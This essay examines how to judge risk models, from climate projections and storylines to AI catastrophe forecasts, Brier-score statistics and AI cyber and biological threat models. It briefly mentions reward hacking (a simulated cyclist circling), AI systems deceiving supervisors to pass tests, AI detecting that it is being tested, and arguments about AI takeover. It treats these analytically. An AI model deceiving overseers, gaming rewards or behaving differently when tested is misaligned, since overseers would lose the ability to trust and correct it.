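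All this deals with uncertainty about the parameters. It can't deal with structural error, which comes from the equations themselves or from what they leave out. In the global model, the Andes were too low and too smooth, and some chains of volcanic islands did not exist. No choice of parameter values puts them back. The team therefore added a term for whatever error remained:

true climate = model's output with the best parameter values + discrepancy

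Nobody can measure the discrepancy between a model and the real climate of 2080, so the team estimated it from the distances between their model and twelve other climate models.

Frigg and colleagues object that the distances between models are evidence about reality only if the models do not share errors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main model projects a 25% fall in London's summer rainfall and the others give between 20% and 30%. If all of them mishandle clouds in the same way, the true fall could be 5%, and comparing the models would not reveal the error. The whole range would then be in the wrong place, which is worse than being somewhat too narrow. The UKCP09 scientists knew about shared errors and described their uncertainty estimate as a likely lower bound. Frigg and colleagues reply that a lower bound is unsuitable for decisions that depend on the numbers.

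Even if a climate model's equations are nearly right, its results may not be, because climate models are nonlinear and a tiny error in the equations can eventually produce a large error in the output. Frigg and colleagues also cite evidence that the errors are already large. Climate models failed to reproduce the American Dust Bowl, the drought of the 1930s, even when researchers fed in the sea temperatures of the time. When 24 models simulated the twentieth century, all showed warming, but their average global temperatures differed widely.

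That last comparison can support one use of the models and undermine another. Frigg and colleagues accept that the world is warming largely because of human activity, and they note that rough knowledge of what is coming may be "reason enough not to go there". A government deciding whether to cut emissions needs to know that continued warming would do serious damage. An error in London's projected rainfall would hardly change that conclusion, but it would matter to an engineer sizing a reservoir for the city, who depends on that figure.

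Their argument shows a gap in the case for trusting UKCP09, though they say this does not prove the projections wrong. Because of the gap, an engineer cannot justify treating the 50% as betting odds and calculating the cheapest reservoir from it. The gap matters less to an engineer who uses the projections to check whether a design would survive a much drier summer, because that check needs only a credible bad case.

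### Possibilities instead of probabilities

Joel Katzav thinks evaluators should ask for credible cases much more often, because they can seldom show that a climate model is adequate for describing how the climate actually behaves. They should usually try to show that its results are real possibilities, meaning ways the climate itself could turn out, and not just outcomes we know too little to rule out. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, again defends interpreting model results as possibilities rather than probabilities, partly in reply to Dethier (2023), in *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models*.

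In an older projection for one path of emissions, the IPCC used its usual method to assign a probability of at least 66% to warming of 1.4–3.1°C by the end of the century. Someone who reads the models as showing possibilities would conclude only that warming in that range can't be ruled out, and would treat whether 4°C is also possible as a separate question.

Critics complain that this discards much of what scientists know and gives decision-makers little they can use. For example, if scientists tell a port authority that a two-metre rise in sea level is possible, the authority will want to know whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. Katzav's position is a little more helpful than the complaint suggests, because he also wants evaluators to say, as far as they can, how remote a possibility is.

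Parker first suggested an answer in 2009, before Katzav raised the problem. As she explains in her article with Gramelsberger and colleagues, evaluators who can't tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose can look for a related purpose where the evidence is clearer. For example, there may be good reason to think a climate model can supply plausible projections even if it is unclear whether it can project the future with a given accuracy. On this view, showing that something could happen is one more purpose a model can serve, and Katzav is advising on which purpose to choose.

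Parker wins the conceptual argument, but the win means little because nearly anything people do with a model can count as a purpose. Katzav's advice is still useful, because users want probabilities and modellers may promise them before they know whether the evidence will support any. The sponsors of UKCP09 fixed what the project would deliver before anyone had published a workable method. But Katzav goes too far in treating possibilities as the normal target. For global temperature, scientists had enough separate kinds of evidence to reject some models' results and put a probability on a range. They lacked such evidence for London's summer rainfall, so his advice looks right there.

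### One storm in a warmer world

Climate scientists can make practical use of possibilities through storylines, each of which follows one possible future in detail, usually without an estimate of how probable it is. The *Technical Summary* of the IPCC's 2021 report, by Arias, Bellouin and colleagues, describes storylines as plausible courses of weather or climate, especially ones that carry high risks.

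Parker describes one version, which its inventors call "tales of future weather". Scientists take a storm that people in a region remember and simulate it with a detailed weather model. They then rerun the simulation with conditions from a warmer future, such as higher sea temperatures. If the second storm drops 40% more rain, they can work out which additional streets would flood. The people who will use the results help choose what the scientists study, so a hospital might ask about its access roads and a water company about its pumps.

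Scientists use storylines to describe local and rare events that standard projections handle poorly. Global models are too coarse to simulate a single cloudburst, and maps of average change draw attention away from rare disasters. If scientists wait for strong evidence about a town's rainfall before telling it anything, the town may build drains that are too small in the meantime.

A storyline has no probability attached, so nobody can check it by counting how often such storms occur. A sceptic can instead check whether the weather model reproduces the original storm under the original conditions, whether the warmer conditions come from a believable simulation and are physically consistent with each other, and whether the flooding follows from the rain. A storyline that passes these checks can show a town where its drains would fail, but the council also needs some idea of how likely each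 disaster is to decide whether to spend its money on drains or on protection against heatwaves.

### What carries over to AI

Several of these scientists' and philosophers' lessons apply to AI, though none of them were writing about it. The hot models did well overall but badly at the one thing that mattered. An AI system could do badly on hacking exercises overall but well at the one step that would otherwise stop a non-expert. A developer therefore needs to test that step separately, so that the system's failures at other steps can't hide its ability at this one.

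The lesson of UKCP09 also applies to expert estimates. Murray and colleagues took estimates from human experts, who may have read the same incident reports, and from language models, which are trained on much the same text. If all the estimates share an error, their spread will not show it, and the true figure may lie outside the simulation's range.

Threat modellers can also use the storyline approach. Without numbers, the account of the attack on the water company is already close to a storyline, and engineers can check it link by link, as a sceptic would check the account of the storm.

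The comparison with AI is weaker for background knowledge, the third support that Baumberger and colleagues describe. People trust climate models outside recorded conditions largely because air and water will obey the same physical laws in 2080 as they do now. No comparable laws describe what an amateur hacker will try next year or what a new AI system will be able to do.

People's choices are also harder to set aside in a threat model. Climate scientists set them aside by assuming a path for emissions and projecting what follows. Threat modellers can do something similar, as Murray and colleagues did when they fixed the ability of the attackers' AI system in advance. But the rest of a threat model is about choices too, and people, unlike clouds, can react to a published projection. If the water company repairs its software in response, the attackers may turn to tricking its employees.

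AI systems also have much shorter records than the climate. Scientists could test the hot models against 37 years of temperatures, and they had been measuring the planet for more than a century. Developers often replace an AI system within months, and by the time anyone has collected a record of its misuse, attackers may be using a newer system.

AI threat models differ in how much evidence analysts have to work with. Ordinary cybercrime leaves victims, losses and police reports, so an analyst of email fraud has data on how often it succeeds without much help from AI. Someone modelling a biological attack has few cases to study but can draw on established biology. An analyst of AI systems that work against the people running them has few cases and little established science. For that threat, evaluators will often have to settle for showing that a course of events is possible and finding out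 which steps it depends on. To attach a probability as well, an analyst has to explain why the experts' shared assumptions are sound, which the UKCP09 team could not do for its twelve climate models.

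## How much can predictive accuracy tell us about a model of catastrophe?

An analyst who wants readers to believe a probability could skip the argument about shared assumptions and point to a record of correct forecasts. Predictive accuracy, or how closely a model's forecasts match what later happens, is an attractive test because anyone can check a public forecast, even someone who knows nothing about hacking or viruses. A forecast with a number and a date is also hard to fake.

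Making predictions also forces analysts to be specific. The claim "AI will make attacks on water companies easier" is vague enough to hold up in almost any future. An analyst who predicts that "amateurs using AI will cut off a town's water at least three times before 2029" must first decide how many attackers there are and how often they succeed, and some analysts will find that they have no opinion on these questions.

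### Can anyone test a theory of doom?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that current training methods produce AI systems whose aims differ greatly from ours. They conclude that such systems, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, replied that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company whose work, critics say, will destroy the world. They want a theory that makes checkable predictions about the AI systems people already use, and they don't demand an actual murderous superintelligence as evidence. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour as almost no evidence because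 companies train AI systems to seem friendly. By that reasoning, a colleague's kindness would be almost no evidence that they aren't planning to harm people.

The most useful reply is S.K.'s *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. S.K. points out that no known AI system could survive without people or take over from them, so a system that wanted to take over would gain nothing by trying. Weak AI systems may therefore be equally likely to behave well whether or not stronger ones would turn on us. If so, by the previous section's rule for comparing hypotheses, their good behaviour favours neither view, however much of it we see. Similarly, a poisoner would also bring the cookies, and we eat them because we already know that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable knowledge about superhuman AI systems, and much of the dispute is about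 what to assume without it.

But if, as this reply implies, good behaviour can't count against the theory, its supporters need to say in advance which bad behaviour would count for it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the chatbot Grok, which made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", as a sign of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that antisemitism is all too human. S.K. replies that hardly any human would start playing Hitler because of a badly worded instruction. Neither side had said beforehand what an alien drive would look like, so Grok's behaviour can't settle the matter.

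A successful prediction also deserves little credit if everyone else would have made it. Some people credit Yudkowsky with predicting that AI systems would find ways to score well without doing what their designers wanted. One reader of the Mechanize essay objected that researchers had seen this happen by 1998. That year, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that rode in circles because they had rewarded it for riding towards a target but had not penalised it for riding away.

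Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general defence, which the online *Book review* quotes at length. They think it's very hard to predict when something will happen or by which route, but easier to recognise that the laws of physics allow it. This is reasonable, but it establishes only what Katzav calls a real possibility. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, identified three further questions the book leaves open: how hard it is to give an AI system the right aims, whether a system with the wrong aims would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

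Another reader of the essay replied that logical arguments count as well as observations, and that some dangers may not appear until AI systems are very capable. That is a good reason to look for dangers before anyone has observed them, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone will die. Barnett and colleagues are right about this, because someone who is nearly certain how a process will end should usually be able to make a surprising and correct prediction about what happens along the way.

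### Are the probabilities worth anything?

Most people who worry about AI are less certain than that and give a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on these numbers. Their first argument is about legitimacy. A government that stops companies from releasing AI systems for download owes an explanation to the people who lose out, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one.

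Narayanan and Kapoor see three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer does, but nothing so far resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to use theory as well, as an astronomer does when estimating the chance of a huge asteroid impact from thousands of small impacts and the physics of what a large one would do. No such theory covers AI. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

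Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting events such as elections) spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The more worried AI experts gave estimates at least a hundred times as high as those of the less worried superforecasters, and few people changed their minds.

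One reader replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the reader asked why governments shouldn't also insist on policies that would help if the risk were high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. But that is a political principle, and someone who thinks that releasing a dangerous AI system also imposes a risk on people without their consent won't accept it.

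Later evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor in some ways but not others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, similarly concluded from inside the field that nobody can show a risk model is valid without outcomes to check it against. But Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that if anyone's numbers deserved weight, the superforecasters' did. Superforecasters have since done worse than AI experts at predicting AI progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Predicting AI progress is different from predicting extinction, but this result weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk.

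Forecasts have also become easy to produce. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI programs now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. They are less reliable on conditional questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate, which governments most need answered. To test whether AI programs can tell cause from coincidence, researchers have them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game that, unlike the release of an AI system, can be replayed from the same point with a single decision changed.

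Bare numbers are also not the only kind of estimate available. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of catastrophe and rated the methods behind them on four criteria:

- rigour: how well the method uses the little evidence there is;
- uncertainty: whether it lets people express their doubts and correct their biases;
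- accessibility: whether a small research group could carry it out;
- utility: whether the results are credible and help people choose policies.

No method was best on all four criteria. The "doomsday argument", which estimates how long humanity will last from our position in its history, is very easy to use but scored very low on the other three. Even a clear method doesn't guarantee consistent estimates. Two groups of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

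None of the four criteria is a record of correct predictions, and for most of these catastrophes no such record exists. Beard and colleagues say the relative importance of their criteria probably depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues come even closer to Parker's view when they say nobody can judge a risk model's quality separately from its intended use.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right to demand an explanation. A risk model built from separate steps, like those of Murray and colleagues, can supply one even if its total is unreliable, because critics can dispute each step, which they can't do when given only a figure such as 3%.

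### How many quiet years would show that a risk is low?

People often take comfort from the fact that nothing terrible has happened yet. Suppose that a catastrophe has the same chance p of happening each year, and that the years are independent. The chance of n quiet years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a quiet record, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

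(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the annual probability is p ≈ 3/n. Showing that a risk is below 0.1% a year therefore takes about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

The record for modern AI is far shorter. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and four years without a catastrophe rule out only an annual chance above about 53% (calculated with the exact formula, because the shortcut is inaccurate for so few years). Even this limit assumes that the chance was the same each year, although AI systems changed enormously over that period.

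A regulator could try to get more data by counting water companies instead of years, but the companies are not independent. Many run the same software, and an AI system that finds a flaw in it could help attackers get into all of those companies in the same week. If 3,000 companies each got through one year without a successful attack, that may be only as much evidence as a few separate cases would provide.

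### How many cases would tell two forecasters apart?

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score. For each question, the scorer takes the forecast probability, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and squares the result. For example, a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens. The forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower is better.

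Suppose a type of catastrophe has a true chance of 1% in each case. One forecaster always says 1%, and another always says 0.1%.

| | Catastrophe happens | It doesn't happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the forecaster who says 1% | 0.980100 | 0.000100 |
| Score of the forecaster who says 0.1% | 0.998001 | 0.000001 |
| Advantage of the correct forecaster | 0.017901 | −0.000099 |

The correct forecaster does slightly worse in 99 cases out of 100 and much better in the remaining one. On average the advantage is

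0.01 × 0.017901 − 0.99 × 0.000099 = 0.000081.

This is tiny compared with how much the advantage varies from case to case. Its standard deviation is

0.018 × √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.00179,

where 0.018 is the distance between the two figures in the bottom row. Over n independent cases, the standard error of the average is 0.00179/√n. For the expected gap to be two standard errors, a common minimum for taking a difference seriously, we need

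0.000081 = 2 × 0.00179/√n,

which gives √n ≈ 44.2 and n ≈ 1,950. About 20 of those cases would be catastrophes. With only 100 cases, there is a 37% chance that no catastrophe happens at all, and then the forecaster who understated the risk tenfold has the better score.

Narayanan and Kapoor get much larger numbers from a related thought experiment, in which two forecasters know the true probability of every event but one never reports a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show by Brier score that the other forecaster is better. The figure is so large partly because the two forecast different sets of events, so luck on everyday questions hides the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, about a hundred thousand would be enough, and only about a thousand of those would concern events with a true chance below 1%. Narayanan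 and Kapoor's conclusion still holds, because there will never be a thousand independent opportunities for extinction on which to score forecasts.

Even on ordinary questions, good forecasters are hard to tell apart. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question on the tournament's scale, but a gap at least that large would occur about 94% of the time if the two teams were equally good.

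### When people heed the warning

A forecast can also fail because people believed it. In 1936, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer had encouraged them to organise, which slowed their impoverishment. The philosopher Ian Hacking later distinguished things that react to how people describe them from things that don't, such as quarks.

The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, among catastrophic predictions that proved wrong. But programmers had spent years repairing the software, so the small number of failures could mean either that the fear was unfounded or that the repairs worked. Sceptics reply that countries which prepared much less also had few failures. This is the right kind of evidence to argue about, because it compares people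 who heeded the warning with people who didn't.

Sometimes a forecaster can allow for how people will react to the forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, worked out conditions for this in 1954. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a successful attack on the water company is 30% minus half of the figure the analyst publishes, because a more alarming figure leads to more repairs. If the analyst publishes 30%, the chance falls to 15% and the forecast is wrong. If the analyst publishes 20%, the chance falls to 20% and the forecast is right. But the company would learn less from the accurate forecast, because it needs to know that the chance is 30% if it does nothing.

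When a decision depends on whether a forecast crosses a threshold, there may be no correct forecast to publish. Suppose a regulator blocks any AI system whose published chance of disaster is 1% or more, and a certain system would have a 5% chance if released. If the analyst publishes 5%, the regulator blocks the system and the chance falls to almost nothing. If the analyst publishes 0.5%, the regulator allows the release and the chance is 5%.

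A forecaster can avoid this problem by making the forecast conditional, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe if the company releases the system. This is more useful, but nobody can check it once the regulator blocks the release. Conditional forecasts for AI also need a clear account of what happens if nobody acts on the warning. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing risks about as much as they do now, and suspect that this assumption usually overstates the danger. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought that AI had no natural baseline of this kind, because companies make their systems more controllable as a normal part of building products people will buy.

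This does not excuse a bad forecast, since someone who raised false alarms every year could also claim to have prevented an attack each time. If the water company repairs its software after a warning, an evaluator can look for attempts to use the repaired flaw, or find out what happened to similar companies that left it open. In Parker's terms, the threat model was adequate in that instance if using it prevented an attack, and this evidence helps an evaluator judge whether it did.

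### What people can test now

Although nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the same threat model usually relies on claims about the next year or two. Todd, a writer on AI, scored 18 months of such forecasts in October 2026, including his own. These are some of the misses:

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
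| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and nearly everyone else expected slower progress than occurred. The scenario *AI 2027*, which many readers had thought extreme, was among the more accurate forecasts. The exercise was useful to Todd, who found that he had given too little weight to a faster trend that began in 2024. He had corrected this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were better.

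However, that one trend lies behind most of the misses, so they are closer to one large error than to a dozen separate ones. Most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output by now. So they misjudged what AI systems could do but were roughly right about some of the consequences. A threat model has to predict both capabilities and consequences, and a good record on one is weak evidence of accuracy on the other.

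For AI systems that work against the people running them, the nearest available test is to look for precursors, which are milder forms of the same behaviour, such as deceiving supervisors to pass a minor test. Barnett and colleagues consider the risks with precedents in existing systems the most plausible. Looking for precursors is a fair test only if the analyst says beforehand which behaviour to expect from which systems, and what its absence would mean. Its absence may mean little because, as S.K. notes, AI systems can often detect when someone is testing them.

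Analysts can also test one step of a threat model at a time. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of controlled trials before adding those results to the model. They also suggest finding out which estimates affect the total most. In the earlier invented example, an attacker had to pass three steps with chances of 10%, 10% and 50%. Correcting the 50% estimate can at most double the total, but correcting either 10% estimate could raise it tenfold, so the 10% estimates are the ones to test first.

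*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Participants were given goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose materials themselves.

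Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading AI systems of mid-2025, with the filters for dangerous requests turned off. Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the internet group, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

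So few people finished the core tasks that the true effect of AI could be anything from cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6, so the result doesn't rule out uplift. It is strong evidence against a risk model that assumed a tenfold increase for novices using these AI systems, but very weak evidence against one that assumed a doubling. Hong and colleagues also combined the evidence from all five tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further, with higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

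The trial leaves most of a biological threat model untested. Its participants did not have to obtain restricted materials, hide what they were doing or turn a virus into a weapon. The trial also does not show how much AI would help a trained biologist. It used AI systems from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

Some of the trial's details may stay useful longer than its headline result. Participants could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells from the AI systems, but for assembling DNA the systems often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. Newer AI systems may well design sequences correctly, and researchers can check that at a computer in a few days. Finding out whether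 these systems can also teach a novice to handle cells would take another laboratory trial.

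## When is a threat model good enough for setting priorities?

People who set priorities can't wait for trials to test every step of a threat model. A government has to split this year's money between water companies, hospitals and laboratories, and a security team has to choose which flaw to fix first.

In Parker's terms, the goal here is to divide limited resources well, which requires less of a model than predicting how often attacks will happen. The model has to rank the options correctly, cover the main pathways to harm, and be right about what each countermeasure would change. Correct absolute figures matter much less. Because the inputs will be rough, the ranking should also stay the same when they are changed within reason.

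### Two wrong models

Suppose attackers using AI could cripple a country's water supply, hospitals, power grid or railways, and that each attack would do $20 billion of damage. The table gives an invented yearly probability for each attack and the figures from two faulty models.

| Target | True yearly chance | Model A: everything tenfold too high | Model B: only railways wrong, a hundredfold too high |
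| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | 0.4% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Hospitals | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Power grid | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Railways | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

Every figure in model A is wrong, but an official who uses it to fund the most likely danger first will still choose the water supply. With model B, which has three figures exactly right, the same official will choose the railways, even though an attack on the water supply is 40 times as likely. Model B is still more accurate by the usual measures. Its figures are off by an average of 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.19 for model A.

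Model A would be a bad guide to other decisions. If a rule demanded emergency action against any danger with a yearly chance of 1% or more, the official would wrongly apply it to water and hospitals. Models built for setting thresholds have to meet different standards. The tenfold error also matters when the official compares AI dangers with other dangers, because an error is harmless to a ranking only if it is about the same size for everything on the list. Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, places threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact. If analysts overstate every AI danger tenfold but get floods right, AI dangers will rank too high against floods.

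Real estimates also have errors that differ from one danger to the next, so how reliably they rank two dangers depends on how far apart the true figures are. Suppose each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a power of ten, or a factor of about three in either direction. The estimates would then wrongly rank hospitals above water about 20% of the time, railways above the power grid about a third of the time, and railways above water only about 1% of the time. An official with estimates this rough should trust that water ranks above railways, but treat the power grid and railways as tied.

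Jackson and colleagues suggest a partial test of stability. If the same factors stay at the top when different experts supply the numbers, the model is at least consistent, though they point out that this doesn't show it is right. Model B would pass if all the experts overrated the danger to railways.

### Ranking the countermeasures

The official can't buy less danger directly, only countermeasures, and the best countermeasure may not address the biggest danger. Suppose there is one available for each target (the costs and effects are again invented):

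| Target | Yearly cost | Cut in the chance of an attack | Expected damage avoided per year | Damage avoided per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water | $20 million | 25% | $20 million | $1.00 |
| Hospitals | $4 million | 60% | $12 million | $3.00 |
| Power grid | $4 million | 50% | $2 million | $0.50 |
| Railways | $0.2 million | 50% | $1 million | $5.00 |

The railways are the smallest danger but have the best countermeasure because it is cheap. With $25 million to spend, the official should protect the railways, the hospitals and the water supply, which avoids $33 million of damage a year.

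An official dividing a fixed budget would make the same choice using model A, because it multiplies every figure in the last column by ten. But model A would make the power grid measure seem to avoid $5 of damage per dollar when it really avoids 50 cents, so an official deciding how large the budget should be would ask for too much.

Model B does no harm at first, because the cheap railway measure is worth funding anyway. That changes if a contractor offers to remove the remaining danger to the railways for $20 million a year. This would actually avoid $1 million of damage, or 5 cents per dollar spent. According to model B, it would avoid $100 million, or $5 per dollar, which is a better return than the hospital measure offers. The official would buy both railway measures and the hospital measure, and have nothing left for water. The damage avoided would fall from $33 million to $14 million.

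### Dangers missing from the list

An official can't rank a danger that nobody has listed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) offers a way to draw up the list. It traces six kinds of catastrophe from source to harm: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, sudden loss of control over AI, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. It also sorts each one along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether it comes from a single AI system or from several interacting. Sorting dangers this way helps to expose gaps. For example, if someone intends the harm in every entry on a list, the list is probably missing accidents.

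Chin's flowcharts also show where someone could interrupt each pathway. But they illustrate only one scenario for each kind of catastrophe and contain no probabilities, so readers can't use them to rank the dangers. For this reason, Touzet and colleagues argue that analysts need both scenarios and estimates. Decision-makers can't weigh one scenario against another without estimates, and analysts tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure when they have no scenarios to guide them.

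No threat model will list every way in which harm could happen. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues thought many current models might give only lower bounds on risk for this reason. Jackson and colleagues consider lower bounds adequate for some purposes, such as finding the dominant pathways to harm or comparing countermeasures, but less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

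Lower bounds on two risks may not show which risk is greater. Suppose one team examines nearly every way to attack the water supply and finds a yearly risk of at least 0.1%. Another examines only one of six ways to attack the power grid and finds a yearly risk of at least 0.05%. Both teams may be right, but nobody can tell from their figures which danger is greater. To compare the figures, an official needs to know that the models leave out about the same share of each danger. The figures must also be true lower bounds, and they may not be if the analysts overestimated the chance of attack by the routes they included.

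### From test scores to damage estimates

SaferAI's cyber risk models are among the most detailed attempts to produce figures that could support such decisions. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, name setting priorities among their uses, both for defences and for further research. The method works like this:

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possibilities. The team favoured common and realistic attacks in which AI was likely to help, and kept nine.
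2. Break each attack into steps. The team took these from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it.
3. Estimate each quantity without AI, using incident reports and other records. An expert then reviews the figures.
4. Match each quantity to a set of test problems for AI systems. The team used Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws.
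5. Ask experts what each quantity would be if a given problem were the hardest that the attackers' AI system could reliably solve. They answer for about five problems of increasing difficulty, and give a range as well as a best guess.
6. Run a simulation many times. Each run picks one expert, draws a value for every quantity from that expert's ranges, and calculates the damage.

The fifth step links test scores to risk. In an invented example, experts put an attacker's chance of getting into a network at 10% without AI, 20% with an AI system that can solve a medium problem, and 40% with one that can solve the hardest. When a developer releases a system that solves problems up to the medium one, an analyst can use the 20% figure to recalculate the damage without consulting the experts again. This is useful for setting priorities, which may need to change several times a year. But the estimates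 are fragile, because the experts have to guess what a system that can solve one test problem could do in a real attack.

Murray and colleagues tested the review in the third step by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending them to an expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, about which there is much more evidence.

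In the nine cyber models, Murray and colleagues found that AI helped most with getting into a network, running malicious code there and doing the final damage. It did not consistently favour either amateurs or the most skilled attackers. A defender might therefore want to start with those three steps. But many attackers get in by deceiving people, and neither set of problems tests an AI system's ability to do this, so the experts had to infer it from the system's hacking skill.

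Human experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, partly because a single scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. One human expert checked the language models' estimates for implausible results. In the scenario that both groups estimated, they largely agreed on how much AI would raise the chance of success, but the language models predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. If the humans were right, the estimates for the other eight scenarios understate dangers that grow because AI makes attacks more numerous, relative to those that grow because it makes attacks more likely to work, and this could change how the scenarios rank.

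### When one AI system helps with every step

An AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at the others. Jackson and colleagues report that most risk models nevertheless treat their quantities as independent, and that analysts can rarely justify this. Modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work, since five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

Suppose an analyst thinks that the next AI system is equally likely to be weak or strong. With a weak system, attackers have a 10% chance at each step, and with a strong one they have a 50% chance, so the average is 30%. For an attack with three steps, the analyst could calculate the chance of success in two ways:

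treating the steps as independent: 0.3³ = 2.7%

using the same AI system throughout: ½ × 0.1³ + ½ × 0.5³ = 6.3%

The correct probability is 6.3%, because the system will be either weak at every step or strong at every step. Assuming independence makes the attack look 2.3 times less likely than it is. A ten-step attack would look about 83 times less likely. The error grows with the number of steps, so long attacks end up too low on a list of priorities.

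Murray and colleagues avoid much of this problem. Their experts estimate every step for an AI system of a stated ability, assuming each time that the attackers have completed the earlier steps. Each run also takes all its values from one expert, so it doesn't mix an optimist's figures with a pessimist's. However, the team did not model the link between the number of attackers and their chance of success, although more people will probably try an attack that usually works. This omission matters most for attacks that AI makes much easier, which are the ones an official most needs to rank correctly.

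### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

Evidence on how well rankings hold up when analysts disagree about the figures comes from the chemical industry. Seven teams in the European project ASSURANCE separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia plant between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine et al., 2002) compared the results.

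Six of the teams calculated how often certain accidents would happen, and for some accidents their answers differed more than ten-thousandfold. This was partly because teams had assumed different lengths for the same pipe, or had forgotten that a pipe was in use for only part of the year. After the organisers gave everyone the same facts and the teams recalculated, most of the gaps shrank to a factor of a hundred or less.

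Estimates for one accident, a break in the equipment for unloading trucks, still differed by a factor of about 14,000. One team had split the accident into four causes but could find data on only one, so it guessed the other three, and those guesses dominated its total. AI risk modellers face the same temptation to break an attack into smaller steps, because doing so looks more rigorous even when nobody has data on those steps.

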